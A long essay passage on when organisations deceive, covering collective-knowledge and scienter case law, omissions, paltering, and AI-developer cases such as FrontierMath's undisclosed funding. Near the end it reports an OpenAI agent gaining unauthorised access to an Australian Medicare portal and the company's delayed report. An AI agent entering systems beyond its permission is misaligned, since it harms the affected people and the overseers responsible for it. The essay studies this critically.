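This view gives the same verdict in every case, which is right if the question is whether the company should correct the page. But the verdict doesn't help a reader decide whether to trust the press officer again, because it doesn't distinguish the officer who set out to fool her in Case A from the one who believed every word in Case E.

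## Whether knowledge held by different people can be added together

In Case D, one engineer knew that the model had failed two tests, and another knew that the retest was easier. If a company knows everything its employees collectively know, the developer had the facts that made its post misleading, and on the knowledge view it could count as a deceiver. If a company knows only what a single employee knows, the post was an honest mistake. Case C is simpler because one engineer knew enough by himself, though he did not write the post.

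American lawyers use the term "collective knowledge" for the sum of what a company's employees know. Courts have let juries rely on it when a company failed to do something the law required, but have been much less willing to do so when the charge is fraud.

### The bank and its good customer

Banks in the United States must report to the government any cash transaction of more than $10,000. Between May 1983 and July 1984, James McDonough went to the same branch of the Bank of New England 31 times and handed a teller two to four cheques at once, each for less than $10,000. Each time he left with more than $10,000 in cash. The bank filed no reports on these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena.

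The bank stood trial for wilfully failing to report. The judge told the jurors that its knowledge was "the sum of the knowledge of all of the employees". By that reasoning, if one employee knew part of the reporting rule and two colleagues knew the rest, the bank knew the whole rule. The jury convicted the bank on 31 counts, but two former head tellers accused of helping it were acquitted.

On appeal, the bank argued that this instruction let a jury convict it merely for having a poor communications network. Judge Bownes rejected the argument in *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987). He reasoned that companies divide knowledge into small components, and that those components together make up what the company knows about an operation, whether or not the employees who handle one component know what the others are doing.

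This rule is fair for a duty like the bank's. The law required the bank to file reports, and filing one means combining knowledge of the rule with the facts about the customer. A bank that saves money by splitting its work among many people can reasonably bear the cost of combining what they know.

The jury may not have relied on this rule, though, because it had evidence that particular employees knew everything that mattered. The head tellers knew what McDonough was doing and knew about the duty to report. A former teller testified that one of them had once deliberately not filed a report because McDonough was "a good customer". Other employees guessed that he was a bookmaker.

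To convict, the jury also had to find that the bank acted wilfully, and the judge gave a separate test for that. The test was met if an employee had wilfully failed to file, or if the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duty. The jurors could assess that indifference by looking at how the bank trained its staff, checked their work and responded to warnings. The judge did not tell them to add the employees' intentions together.

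### Why intentions do not add up

Combining facts makes some sense, because a fact is the same whoever holds it. If somebody wrote down on one page what each engineer in Case D knew, any reader could see what was wrong with the post.

Intentions cannot be combined in this way. Suppose a marketing manager wants to impress readers with the model, and an engineer on another floor knows something that would put them off. Combining the manager's wish with the engineer's knowledge does not produce an intention to deceive, because that would require somebody to choose the words in order to hide something, and neither of them did.

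The sum of what different people know is an odd thing to call knowledge. The engineer in Case D who knew about the failures also thought the retest was fair, and would have changed his mind if he had learned what his colleague knew. But if the company has both engineers' states of mind, one could just as well say that it believed the retest was fair as that it knew the retest was easier. The judge's instruction avoids this problem by counting what employees know and ignoring what they get wrong, so the company is treated as knowing more than any of its employees. Besides these two facts, somebody also had to know what the post said and how readers would understand it in order to know that it would mislead them.

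American courts have long drawn a similar line. Judge Garwood collected several of their decisions in *Southland Securities Corporation v. INSpire Insurance Solutions Inc.* (2004). In 1959, a federal appeals court accepted that a company may sometimes be held responsible for the "composite knowledge" of its agents, but refused to extend this to deceit, which requires intent. In 1988, a federal court in New York held that a company can have a particular state of mind only when a single individual has it.

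### Whose mind counts when investors sue

Most of the later argument is about securities fraud. US law forbids companies to mislead investors, but an investor who sues must show scienter, which means an intent to deceive. The courts of appeals also accept a high degree of recklessness. Since 1995, the complaint must also state particular facts that support a "strong inference" of scienter. Judges apply this test before the investor can demand the company's internal documents. A company that wins at this stage may still have deceived people, because the court has only found that the complaint did not allege enough.

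*Southland* concerned INSpire, a company that sold software and administrative services to insurers. On 11 December 1998 INSpire cut its earnings forecast, and its share price fell from about $31 to less than $18. Investors accused its executives of praising software that they knew had critical flaws.

In *Southland Securities Corp. v. INSpire Insurance Solutions*, Garwood decided whether a company's statement was fraudulent by considering the state of mind of the officials who made or issued it, and of anyone who ordered it, approved it, or supplied information or wording for it. He would not consider the collective knowledge of all the company's employees, or hold an executive responsible for an unsigned statement just because of her job title. The court upheld most of the dismissal. According to Grabill, it revived only a narrow part of the claims, against INSpire and its chief executive.

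The rule covers people who supply information, so a company cannot escape it just by using an honest press officer. If a manager at the developer gives her a list of forty passed tests in order to mislead the public, his state of mind counts. The silent engineer in Case C is outside the rule unless he supplied information that the press officer used. An investor cannot rely on what the two engineers in Case D knew, even if they did supply information, because neither intended to mislead anyone or knew of a serious risk that the post would mislead people.

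### A million cars that nobody sold

An outsider often cannot tell who approved a statement. In *Makor Issues & Rights, Ltd. v. Tellabs Inc.* (2008), Judge Posner considered whether investors must name the person responsible before suing a company for fraud.

Tellabs made equipment for fibre-optic networks. It told investors that demand for its main product, the TITAN 5500, was still strong and that the successor, the 6500, was "available now". According to the complaint, its largest customer had halved its orders for the 5500, and Tellabs was sending customers tens of millions of dollars' worth of equipment they had not asked for. So much of it came back that the company had to lease extra storage space. Tellabs shipped no 6500s during the roughly six months the complaint covered.

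Posner began with an innocent explanation, in which a clerk accidentally overstates the company's earnings and its executives repeat the figure in good faith. Even if the executives were careless in missing the error, the company would not have committed fraud. He thought the idea of collective intent was coherent, since a panel of judges who agree on a decision can share an intent. But he worried that a series of separate acts inside a company can look like fraud from outside even when nobody involved was both dishonest and acting for the company.

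He illustrated the last condition with an embezzler who hides his thefts, knowing that the company will overstate its assets to investors as a result. The embezzler's knowledge does not make the company guilty of fraud, because he is stealing for himself.

Posner then imagined General Motors announcing that it had sold one million SUVs in 2006 when it had sold none. An outsider could infer fraud without naming anyone, because such a dramatic announcement would have needed approval from officials who knew enough about the company to see that it was false. He thought it "exceedingly unlikely" that every senior manager involved in Tellabs's statements had been ignorant about the company's two most important products. Courthouse News reported that the investors won the appeal.

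The SUV example supports the inference that at least one individual knew the truth, even if we cannot say who. Readers sometimes take it as support for adding different people's knowledge together, but the inference does not require this.

The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, took a similar position the same year in *Teamsters v. Dynex*. A pension fund sued Dynex Capital over bonds backed by loans on manufactured homes. Judge Moore recounts in *In re Omnicare, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2014) that the Second Circuit refused to require a successful claim against a named officer in every case. The fund still lost because it had not identified any information inside the company showing that the statements were misleading.

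This route remains narrow. *Structural Scienter*, Erickson's 2024 survey of the field, found that neither the Second Circuit nor the Ninth Circuit, which has made similar statements, had yet relied on collective scienter to let a case go ahead. The developer's post would be a weak candidate for this approach. Its model passed 38 of 40 tests at the first attempt and the other two later, so the post's claim is much less dramatic than the one in the example of the million imaginary cars. An investor would have a stronger case with evidence that the executives had met to discuss the two failures before release.

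### Omnicare and the silent executive

Omnicare, which supplied medicines to elderly people in 47 states, said in its annual reports that it believed its billing complied with the law in all material respects. Its head of internal audit, John Stone, had run audits that allegedly found false claims for payment from government health programmes. When the audits became public, investors sued the company and several of its officers.

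An earlier decision of the same appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, had suggested that a company knows whatever any employee knows in the course of his work. Moore thought this went too far, because a company could then be liable for a statement about a product if a junior employee in another country knew something that contradicted it. But she also thought that looking only at the speaker's own state of mind would let companies escape liability through willful ignorance.

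She therefore adopted a middle rule from the legal scholars Patricia Abril and Ann Morales Olazábal. It lets a court consider the state of mind of the person who made the statement and of anyone who authorised, prepared, supplied information for, reviewed or approved it beforehand. The court may also consider the state of mind of any senior manager or director who ratified, recklessly disregarded or tolerated the statement afterwards. Abril and Olazábal had proposed adding the state of mind of the corporation itself, but Moore left out this "highly theoretical" part. Omnicare won. The court accepted that two of the audits could make its statements false if the allegations about them were true, but found that the plaintiffs had not alleged enough about anyone's state of mind.

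Under this rule, the engineer's rank matters in Case C. If the head of testing read the post and tolerated it, the rule might count his state of mind, but it would not count that of an ordinary engineer who did the same. This fits the idea that senior people have more responsibility for what the company says, but it would be strange to conclude that the engineer's silence was innocent because of his rank.

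The Sixth Circuit applied the rule to a silent executive in *Doshi v. General Cable* (2016). Mathias Sandoval ran the division that included the company's operations in Brazil. Investors claimed that he learned of thefts and accounting errors there in January 2012 and did not tell headquarters until September. According to Simpson Thacher's *Sixth Circuit* (2016), the court attributed his knowledge, but not his state of mind, to the company, even if he had been reckless in passing on his division's figures. Lane Powell's *Sixth Circuit Affirms Dismissal on Scienter Grounds in Doshi v. Gen'l Cable* (2016) explains that this was because investors had not alleged that he drafted, reviewed or approved the public statements.

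So a company can know that its accounts are wrong and publish them without committing fraud. "Know" here means only that the law treats the company as having the information, not that anybody used it dishonestly. The treatment of Sandoval's figures is harder to defend. The *Omnicare* rule covers people who supply information for a statement, and a divisional head who recklessly sends in bad numbers seems to do that.

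### Employees who raised the alarm

*Jackson v. Abernathy* (2020) is probably the closest of these cases to the developer's post, because it also concerned failed tests. Kimberly-Clark and a related company, Avanos, sold surgical gowns to protect health workers from diseases such as Ebola, and told the public that the gowns met the highest of four protection standards. Ronald Jackson, an investor, claimed that senior executives knew the gowns had failed many quality tests.

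Jackson relied on three employees who had testified in a separate consumer case in California. One had held a meeting about the failures, and another had prepared documents on them for senior managers. The third said that the chief executive, Thomas Falk, had known about the problem. But the second employee later clarified that he had only assumed Falk received the documents. The trial court found too little evidence about what Falk had learned, and Jackson did not appeal on that point.

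The Second Circuit ruled against Jackson. It accepted that the three employees knew about problems with the gowns, but found "no connective tissue" between the employees and the public statements, because the complaint did not show that they had helped write or review those statements. The court could not infer that someone senior must have known just because Jackson called the gowns a key product. It also found that the employees had no fraudulent intent of their own, since they had tried to draw attention to the failures.

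This last point is right about the employees, and it shows why their knowledge was such poor evidence of fraud by the company. People who report a problem they know about are not deceivers. It would be natural to blame anyone who received a clear warning and approved the claim anyway, but Jackson could not identify such a person.

In the California case, a jury had found that the companies intentionally misled consumers about the same gowns. The Second Circuit did not think this settled the question, because different people's states of mind might matter under the two laws. A company can therefore be shown to have intentionally deceived the surgeons who wear its gowns without being shown to have intentionally deceived the investors who buy its shares. The two results are consistent, but a reader could still reasonably wonder whether the company lied.

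### Collective intent and the cigarette companies

Missing documents were much less of a problem in the US government's case against the cigarette manufacturers. Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in 2006 that the companies had deceived the public for decades about the dangers of smoking. They appealed, arguing that she had relied on collective intent instead of finding that particular people had the necessary intent.

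In *United States v. Philip Morris* (2009), the federal appeals court in Washington doubted that collective intent was a sound legal theory. But it did not have to decide, because the evidence supported the conclusion that individual executives had known their companies' statements were false. The case therefore supports the group-intent view less than its subject might suggest. As in Lackey's stylised version of Philip Morris, the people at the top knew enough for the company to be blameworthy on the simpler views too.

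### What each rule rewards

The main policy argument against pooling is that it turns negligence into fraud. A large organisation is already more likely than a small one to employ someone who knew that a claim was misleading, and with pooling, no single employee needs to have known the whole truth. Investors could then sue after almost any serious error by searching the company for people who each knew part of the truth. Moore notes that Congress raised the standard for complaints partly to discourage such lawsuits, which companies may settle just to avoid the cost of a trial.

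Refusing to pool knowledge also has a drawback, since it rewards a company for keeping its testers away from its writers. Moore quotes a 1989 article in which Craig Griffin warned that companies could practise "conscious ignorance" by cutting off communication between departments.

Moore thought the middle rule largely solved both problems. It covers the case of a junior employee who feeds false information to his superiors to defraud the public, and it protects a company when the only person who knew better had nothing to do with the statement. But it does not cover the developer's shortened weekly report, because everyone who supplied information did so honestly.

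Erickson proposes that courts also consider how a company has organised itself and what it has done to prevent fraud. She argues that structures that stop information from moving make fraud more likely and also ensure that no speaker has the state of mind the law requires. Under American sentencing guidelines, courts already consider a company's compliance programme when measuring its blame. Her proposal resembles Bant's systems intentionality, though Erickson defends hers mainly as a way to deter fraud at a reasonable cost.

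Companies can have poor reporting structures for innocent reasons, though, so a court that treated every such structure as intent to defraud would count honest mistakes as fraud.

Many of these cases can be handled without adding anyone's knowledge together. In *Southland*, Garwood mentions a 1985 decision about Warner Communications, in which the court suggested that investors might succeed by showing that management had recklessly failed to set up a procedure for getting correct information to the market. An executive may not know about the failed tests but still know that nobody checks safety claims against the test records. If she approves the post anyway, her own knowledge makes her reckless, so the extended knowledge view already covers her.

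This would make Case D also depend on what the head of communications knew. If she knew that her staff never checked with the test team, the company may have been reckless. If everyone reasonably thought that the usual checks had worked, the two engineers' knowledge should not make the post deceitful.

### The ignition switch

General Motors is a real example of scattered knowledge, with much worse consequences. In 2014 the company recalled millions of small cars because the ignition switch could slip out of the "run" position while someone was driving. This would cut the engine and prevent the airbags from inflating in a crash. GM hired the lawyer Anton Valukas to find out why the recall had taken more than ten years.

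His report described how people in different parts of the company knew different relevant facts. Engineers who dealt with stalling knew that the switch could slip, but they treated this as an inconvenience for customers because they did not connect it with the airbags. The people who investigated crashes knew that airbags had failed, but for years they did not know that the switch could be responsible. An engineer had also approved a stronger switch in 2006 without giving it a new part number, so investigators who compared older cars with newer ones thought that both had the same switch.

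Adding these facts together seems to give a poor description of what happened at GM in the early years. It implies that GM knew years before the recall that it was selling cars with a potentially deadly defect, and that every assurance that the cars were safe was a knowing falsehood. The engineers had made a terrible mistake about their own product, and GM failed to protect its customers, but the people vouching for the cars were not hiding a danger they understood.

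Refusing to add the facts together also seems unattractive, because a company that benefits legally from scattered information has less reason to change the habits that keep it scattered. Some employees told Valukas, for example, that they had not taken notes at safety meetings because they thought the company's lawyers did not want them to. Valukas was also working for GM, which is a reason for some caution about a report that attributes so much to confusion.

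The criminal case that followed did not depend on pooling different employees' knowledge. In a 2015 settlement with federal prosecutors, GM agreed to pay $900 million and admitted that it had concealed the defect from its regulator and misled consumers about safety. According to the agreed facts, the concealment began in the spring of 2012, when some employees understood that the switch could stop airbags from working. Prosecutors therefore started from when people in the company had put the facts together, rather than from the much earlier time when different people held them separately.

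That seems the right place to start a charge of deceit. For the earlier years, the better complaint is that GM was negligent and should have recalled the cars. Negligence is still a serious accusation when people have died, and the penalties for it, if large enough, also give the company a reason to bring its information together.

### A law about procedures

British law now approaches the incentive problem differently. Since September 2025, under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, a large organisation in the UK has been guilty of an offence if an employee, agent or other associated person commits fraud to benefit it, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent the fraud. An organisation counts as large if it meets at least two of three conditions: more than 250 employees, turnover above £36 million, and assets above £18 million.

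Prosecutors do not have to show that any director ordered the fraud or knew about it. The organisation can defend itself by proving that its procedures were reasonable, or that it was reasonable in the circumstances to have none. Directors therefore gain little by staying ignorant, since their ignorance may suggest that the procedures were bad.

The offence concerns the organisation's procedures rather than its state of mind, but it still requires a person to have committed fraud, which depends on that person's state of mind. If the press officer in Case A was dishonest in the way that the criminal law requires, and wrote the post to win sales, the developer would have to defend its procedures. In Case D nobody was dishonest, so there was no fraud for the developer to prevent, although its procedures may be much worse than in Case A.

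## When silence deceives

Under Britain's Fraud Act 2006, a person can also commit fraud by dishonestly failing to disclose something they have a legal duty to disclose, intending to gain by it or cause someone a loss. Without such a duty, silence is much harder to condemn. Every organisation knows far more than it publishes, and nobody thinks a bakery deceives its customers by not mentioning a dispute with its landlord. But the engineer who leaves the developer's post uncorrected in Case C, and the company that leaves the page up in Case E, seem to be doing something worse.

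### Causing a false belief and leaving one in place

In "The Intent to Deceive" (1977), Chisholm and Feehan distinguished eight kinds of deception. As Mahon explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they thought a victim could acquire a false belief, keep one, lose a true one, or remain without a true one, and that a deceiver could either cause each result or allow it. Four of these kinds matter most for organisations.

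A company causes a false belief when it publishes something like the developer's post. It sustains one if it sends a glowing letter from another user to reassure a customer who has started to doubt the post. Chisholm and Feehan's test is whether she would have given up the belief if the company had not acted. A company prevents a true belief if it pays a departing engineer never to mention the retest, so that customers who have no opinion about it never form one. It fails to correct a false belief in a case like one of Mahon's, where a newspaper reports that a chief executive has resigned because of his health. His colleagues know he was forced out for mismanaging the company's money, but they let the story stand.

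Mahon has argued that keeping people from a true belief is not deception. Someone who has no idea what the capital of Estonia is isn't mistaken, unlike someone who thinks it is Riga. On this argument, paying the engineer keeps customers uninformed without deceiving them.

The distinction seems right, but customers usually have some belief about what a company hasn't told them. People who buy a ladder assume, without being told, that it will hold their weight. People who pay to use an AI model may similarly assume that its maker would have mentioned a serious failure. Hiding the failure leaves them with a false belief.

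Silence is rarely a lie, because a liar has to state something, but it can be one when people have agreed to treat silence as a statement. Mahon cites the Californian case *People v. Meza* (1987), in which a prospective juror kept quiet and did not raise his hand in response to questions. The court treated this as answering no and found him guilty of perjury. Similarly, if a regulator asked all developers to report failed tests by Friday and announced that it would record silence as "none", a company with failed tests could lie by not replying.

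### Who has to speak

Suppose that a rival company also knew about the failed tests in Case C, as did a journalist who was holding the story until Sunday. Like the engineer, both let readers go on believing the post. If knowingly allowing a false belief were enough for deception, all three would be deceivers. Many philosophers therefore hold that silence deceives only when the silent person had a duty to speak.

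In *Positive and Negative Relevance*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett argues against including duties in the basic idea of letting something happen. If we say a person let something happen only when it was his job to prevent it, Bennett argues, we can no longer treat "it was not my special responsibility" as an excuse and ask how good it is. He would presumably say that the rival, like the engineer, let readers stay misled, and then consider what each could say in their defence.

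This describes what happened more tidily, but duties still affect who deserves blame for deceit. Where there is a clear duty, an omission can be as bad as almost any act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* gives the example of parents who fail to feed their children.

A company's duty to speak must come from something other than its duty not to deceive. Otherwise its silence would be deceptive because it had a duty to speak, and it would have that duty because its silence was deceptive.

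A duty to speak can come from a special relationship. A doctor must tell her patient about a bad test result even if he doesn't ask, and a trustee must tell the people whose money he manages about a loss. Strangers usually owe each other much less. In 1980 the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction of Vincent Chiarella, who worked for a financial printer in New York. He had worked out from documents at work which companies were about to receive takeover bids, and had bought their shares. The people who sold him the shares would have wanted to know about the bids, but he was not their adviser or agent and had no duty to tell them.

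A danger can create a duty to disclose it, even between strangers. If a manufacturer learns that its ladders crack in frost, it should warn their owners, although it never said anything about frost. Sometimes a statute imposes the duty and specifies who must be told. American carmakers, for example, must report a safety defect to the federal regulator within five working days of determining that it exists.

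Breaking a duty to disclose is not always deception, though. Silence misleads only if the audience draws a false conclusion from it or keeps a false belief because of it. The Bank of New England broke the law by not reporting a customer's withdrawals, but this misled the government only if officials took the absence of a report to mean that nobody had made such withdrawals. When silence does mislead, the four views disagree about it in the same way as they do about a misleading statement.

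### A statement that turns out to be false

A company's duty to speak is perhaps clearest when its own earlier statement was false, because the company created the belief that needs correcting. In *Stransky v. Cummins Engine* (1995), a US appeals court described a duty to correct a statement about past or present facts within a reasonable time if the company believed the statement when it made it but later discovers that it was false all along.

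The court distinguished this from a duty to update a statement that was true when the company made it, and refused to impose that duty. English judges had been stricter in *With v O'Flanagan* (1936), where a doctor selling his practice said truthfully in January that it brought in about £2,000 a year. He then fell ill, and by the time the buyers signed in May, most of the patients had gone. He did not tell the buyers, and the Court of Appeal let them undo the contract.

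In Case E the post was false from the start, so the company needs to accept only the narrower duty to correct. Its duty to new readers is fairly clear, because the page is still misleading them. But people who read the post in its first month may have chosen the model because of it and may still be using the model every day. If the company quietly deletes the page, it protects new readers, but the earlier ones still believe that the model met the original standard. The company has to tell them that the post was false, perhaps with a notice to customers.

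"Reasonable time" includes time to check. Someone has to confirm from the update log that the tests changed, since a wrong correction would help nobody. Meanwhile, the company can add a note to the page saying that it is reviewing the claim. The checking starts to look like an excuse if the company waits for months without adding a note, knowing that people are still relying on the post.

The engineer in Case C made no statement himself. His duty is mainly to tell somebody at the company, which in turn has a duty to tell its readers. (Whether his knowledge already counts as the company's is again the problem of pooled knowledge.) If he tells a manager who could change the page, and the manager does nothing, the manager's silence misleads readers, not the engineer's.

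### The child who ate the cake

American investors can sue over some silences but not others. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), Justice Sotomayor explained the difference using the example of a child who has eaten a whole cake. Telling his parents nothing is a pure omission, while telling them that he had dessert is a half-truth.

Macquarie owned a company that stored liquids, including a heavy fuel oil containing about 3% sulphur, in large terminals. In 2016 the United Nations' shipping agency adopted a rule limiting the sulphur in ships' fuel to 0.5% by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the rule in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for the heavy oil was declining, and its share price fell about 41%.

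Moab Partners, an investor, sued for securities fraud. Another regulation, Item 303, requires companies to describe known trends reasonably likely to materially affect their income. The appeals court held that breaking this requirement could support a fraud claim by itself, but the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The fraud rule forbids omitting facts necessary to make "the statements made" not misleading, so an investor has to identify a statement that the omission made misleading. Sotomayor contrasted this with a 1933 law on documents for new share issues, in which Congress expressly penalised omitting required facts.

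Moab and the US government replied that investors know companies must describe such trends, so when a report does not mention one, investors conclude that there is none. This is a plausible account of how silence can mislead. The Court answered that accepting this argument would remove the words "statements made" from the rule and turn a rule about fraud into one about disclosure. The Court's answer concerns what the rule covers and leaves open whether a silent company can deceive people in the ordinary sense.

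The Court also defined a pure omission narrowly, as saying nothing "in circumstances that do not give any particular meaning to that silence". Its simplest example was a company that never files the required discussion. A company that files a discussion of trends but leaves out the worst one is closer to telling a half-truth. Moab and the government insisted that the case was about half-truths, but the Court declined to decide when a half-truth makes a statement misleading. It noted that the regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, can still act against companies that break its disclosure rules.

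The developer's post is a half-truth because it gives the test results but leaves out the easier retest. It is less clear how much a company must add once it has raised a subject. The Court cited the example of a property seller who mentions two new roads that may be built nearby but not a third that might cut the property in half. The seller has to mention the third road, but perhaps not other drawbacks, such as a neighbour's noisy dog.

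One objection is that this line rewards companies for saying less. If the developer had published nothing about its tests, investors could not sue it for misleading them about the tests, even though the public would know less than it does from the post.

The best defence of the line between half-truths and silence is that a half-truth stops people from looking further. The child's parents may ask what he has been eating if he says nothing, but they will probably not ask after he says he had dessert. Similarly, a customer who has heard nothing about a model's tests can ask for the results or buy from someone else. This defence works only if people notice silence and become suspicious.

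### Whether people treat silence as bad news

In theory, buyers should treat a hidden score as a bad one. Suppose that every model has a safety score from 1 to 5, that each score is equally common, and that a company can show or hide its score but cannot fake it. If every company hid its score, buyers would expect a 3, so companies with a 4 or a 5 would gain by showing theirs. Buyers would then realise that a hidden score must be 3 or lower and would expect a 2, so companies with a 3 would show theirs too. That would lower the expected score to 1.5, so companies with a 2 would also show theirs, and buyers would know that any score still hidden was a 1.

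The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published versions of this argument in 1981. If it holds, silence gives away the bad news and there is no need for a duty to disclose. But it assumes that buyers know there is a score to hide. Suppose instead that half of all companies have never tested their models, and that those models are as good on average as the tested ones. Out of 100 companies, 50 have nothing to show, and the 20 whose scores are 1 or 2 keep quiet. A buyer who understands all this should expect a silent company's model to score

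(50 × 3 + 10 × 1 + 10 × 2) / 70 ≈ 2.6.

Companies with a test result of 1 or 2 now do better by staying silent, because buyers cannot tell them apart from companies that never tested. Silence therefore protects a company best when outsiders do not know there is anything to ask about.

Real buyers may also be less careful than those in the theory. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple game in which senders could reveal private information to receivers or withhold it. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

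Customers seldom get that kind of feedback about safety, because they may never learn what a company chose not to publish. The defence of the legal line therefore assumes that customers are more vigilant than people were in the experiment. Silence is not always deceptive, but if a company knows its customers will take silence as good news, it cannot fairly blame them for not asking.

### Why keeping quiet feels better than lying

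People also judge silence less harshly than speech. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, gave 57 students two stories about people who meant to harm someone. In one, a tennis player knows that his opponent is allergic to cayenne pepper. He either recommends a salad dressing that contains it or says nothing while his opponent orders that dressing. Thirty-seven students (65%) judged saying nothing less immoral.

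In the other story, Ellen sees Lyle cause a car accident but does not want the police to punish him. She either tells them that the other driver failed to stop or tells them nothing. Thirty-nine students (68%) judged her silence less bad than her lie, and none judged it worse. Some wrote that she had a right to mind her own business. Others said that her silence had less effect, because the police could still have found Lyle at fault.

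Such leniency is reasonable in everyday life, because people who fail to speak often don't know the facts, whereas people who lie usually do. Spranca and colleagues think the students applied this reasoning where it did not fit. In a second experiment, they stated explicitly that John and Ellen were about to speak when somebody else made it unnecessary. Of 35 students who saw no difference in intention in at least one of the stories, 12 still judged the act worse. In Ellen's story only 5 of 33 did. The second experiment differed from the first in other ways too, but the drop suggests that people may excuse silence less when they can see its purpose. A false announcement has a text and usually an author, but a decision not to announce something may have neither, so people often cannot see the purpose of an organisation's silence.

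A person can mislead without lying by saying something true. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) calls this "paltering". In one of its examples, a company's sales have grown for ten years but will probably be flat next year. When asked about next year, a negotiator answers that sales have grown consistently for the past ten. Of 184 executives on a negotiation course, 52% said they paltered in some or most of their negotiations, and 57% said they left false beliefs uncorrected. Only 21% said they told outright lies that often.

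In another study, 550 people imagined selling a used car that had twice failed to start. A buyer asked whether it had ever had problems. Some participants could either tell the truth or claim that the car had never had problems, and 55% chose the lie. Others could tell the truth or say that the car drove smoothly and had started in extreme cold the week before, and 71% chose that answer. More people chose it than chose the lie, even though it gave them a 60% chance of making the sale and earning a $1 bonus, compared with 80% for the lie. Telling the truth gave them a 30% chance.

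In later experiments, Rogers and colleagues found that palterers who got caught suffered reputational harm similar to that of liars, and that people judged paltering more harshly when it answered a direct question. A customer who learns about the retest thinks about what the developer's post led her to believe, even though its writer may well think of it as true.

In 2025 Harvard revoked the tenure of Francesca Gino, one of the paper's co-authors, over allegations, which she denies, of data falsification in other work. In Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a web page on who collected the data for this paper, three of her colleagues say that she was involved only in the survey of executives, and the fourth does not know. The executives' answers therefore need more caution than the results of the used-car experiment.

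### ExxonMobil's climate projections

Hormio's invented oil company, whose advertisements contradicted what its scientists knew, has a well-known real counterpart in Exxon, later ExxonMobil. In *Science*, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023) compared global warming projections that its scientists had reported between 1977 and 2003 with the temperatures that followed. Depending on the method, between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate. On average they predicted warming of about 0.2°C per decade, which was close to what happened.

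The company spoke publicly about the climate in those years. Its chief executive, Lee Raymond, said in 1999 that climate projections rested on unproven models or sheer speculation, and in 2000 it ran a newspaper advertisement titled "Unsettled Science". Because the company raised the subject itself and addressed the public directly, readers needed no special relationship with it to expect that it would include its own scientists' results. A reader of "Unsettled Science" would hardly have guessed that the company's researchers had been making confident and fairly consistent projections for two decades.

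ExxonMobil says that those who claim "Exxon knew" are wrong, and that critics have recast well-intended internal policy debates as a disinformation campaign. It has also pointed out that its scientists published much of their research in journals.

That last point is a good answer to a charge of secrecy, but a weaker one to a charge of misleading the public. Most people who read a newspaper advertisement do not look up articles on atmospheric physics, so publication did not correct the impression the advertisements left.

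Establishing who knew is harder. An environmental manager circulated a briefing on the greenhouse effect among Exxon's management in 1982, so the research reached people outside the laboratory. But the accuracy of the projections doesn't show what the people who approved advertisements eighteen years later had read or believed. This doesn't matter on the effect view, but the personal-intent and knowledge views both require more evidence about those people.

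### Who paid for FrontierMath

In November 2024 the research institute Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. Epoch had paid mathematicians to write the problems and said they were new and unpublished, so models could not have learned the answers in advance. On 20 December OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them. Earlier models had solved less than 2%. Around the same time, Epoch thanked OpenAI for supporting the benchmark in a revised version of its paper.

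OpenAI had funded the work and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch's leaders knew this from the start, but many of the mathematicians did not. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's directors, said in January 2025 that Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch. He said Epoch had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder to be open with contributors. Epoch also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems, and that Epoch was keeping some problems back to check the results. Epoch's lead mathematician thought OpenAI's score was genuine.

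The mathematicians had a strong claim to be told, because they were deciding whether to do the work, and some said afterwards that they might not have contributed if they had known. Readers of the paper also had a claim, because scientists normally name their funders, and a paper that names none suggests that it has no funder readers need to worry about. The description of the problems as unpublished also made it natural to assume that no AI company had the answers. The silence was therefore closer to a half-truth than to a pure omission.

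The contract explains why Epoch kept quiet, but a promise of secrecy to one party does not cancel a duty to another. Epoch could have told the mathematicians that an AI company was paying and that it was not free to say which one. They would not have known everything they wanted to, but they would have known that something was missing and could have refused to take part. The contract also does not explain why OpenAI wanted the secrecy. None of this shows that anybody wanted to fool the mathematicians, and Epoch's account suggests that it put its agreement with a funder first. On the knowledge view, Epoch's silence may still be deception if it realised what contributors would assume.

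### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out computer tasks by itself, gained unauthorised access to an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September.

OpenAI did not know about the access until August, so nobody there was keeping it secret before then. Whether the company should have watched its agents more closely is a question about negligence. The silence relevant to deception lasted between ten and forty days, from the day in August when the company found out until 10 September.

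The government had a stronger claim to be told than readers of a benchmark paper, although OpenAI may never have told it anything about Medicare. An OpenAI system had entered the government's portal, and only the government could close the security gap, check what the agent had reached and warn anyone whose records were at risk. To do any of this, it had to know about the intrusion. It also had no particular reason to ask OpenAI about one, so the company's silence would not have seemed suspicious.

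The most innocent explanation for the delay would be that OpenAI was checking what the agent had done before making a serious report. That could justify delaying the report by some days, but it is a weaker reason for holding back a short preliminary warning. The danger created a duty to warn, and people at the company broke it if they knew enough to give such a warning and did not.

Whether OpenAI also deceived anyone depends on what it was telling people in those weeks. If it said nothing about its agents' security, it left the government ignorant, which on Mahon's account is deception only if officials also believed something false, such as that the portal was secure. If it assured the government or the public that it had disclosed all such incidents, and somebody who approved that assurance knew about the portal, its silence about Medicare would have made the assurance false.

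## Lawsuits and rules on AI developers' safety statements

A developer that misleads the public about safety can break ordinary consumer law. California, New York and the European Union now also have rules specifically for AI developers. These laws require different states of mind, so the same announcement may break one but not another. In 2026 several American states sued OpenAI, partly over what it had told people about the safety of its models.

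### California's rule and its exception

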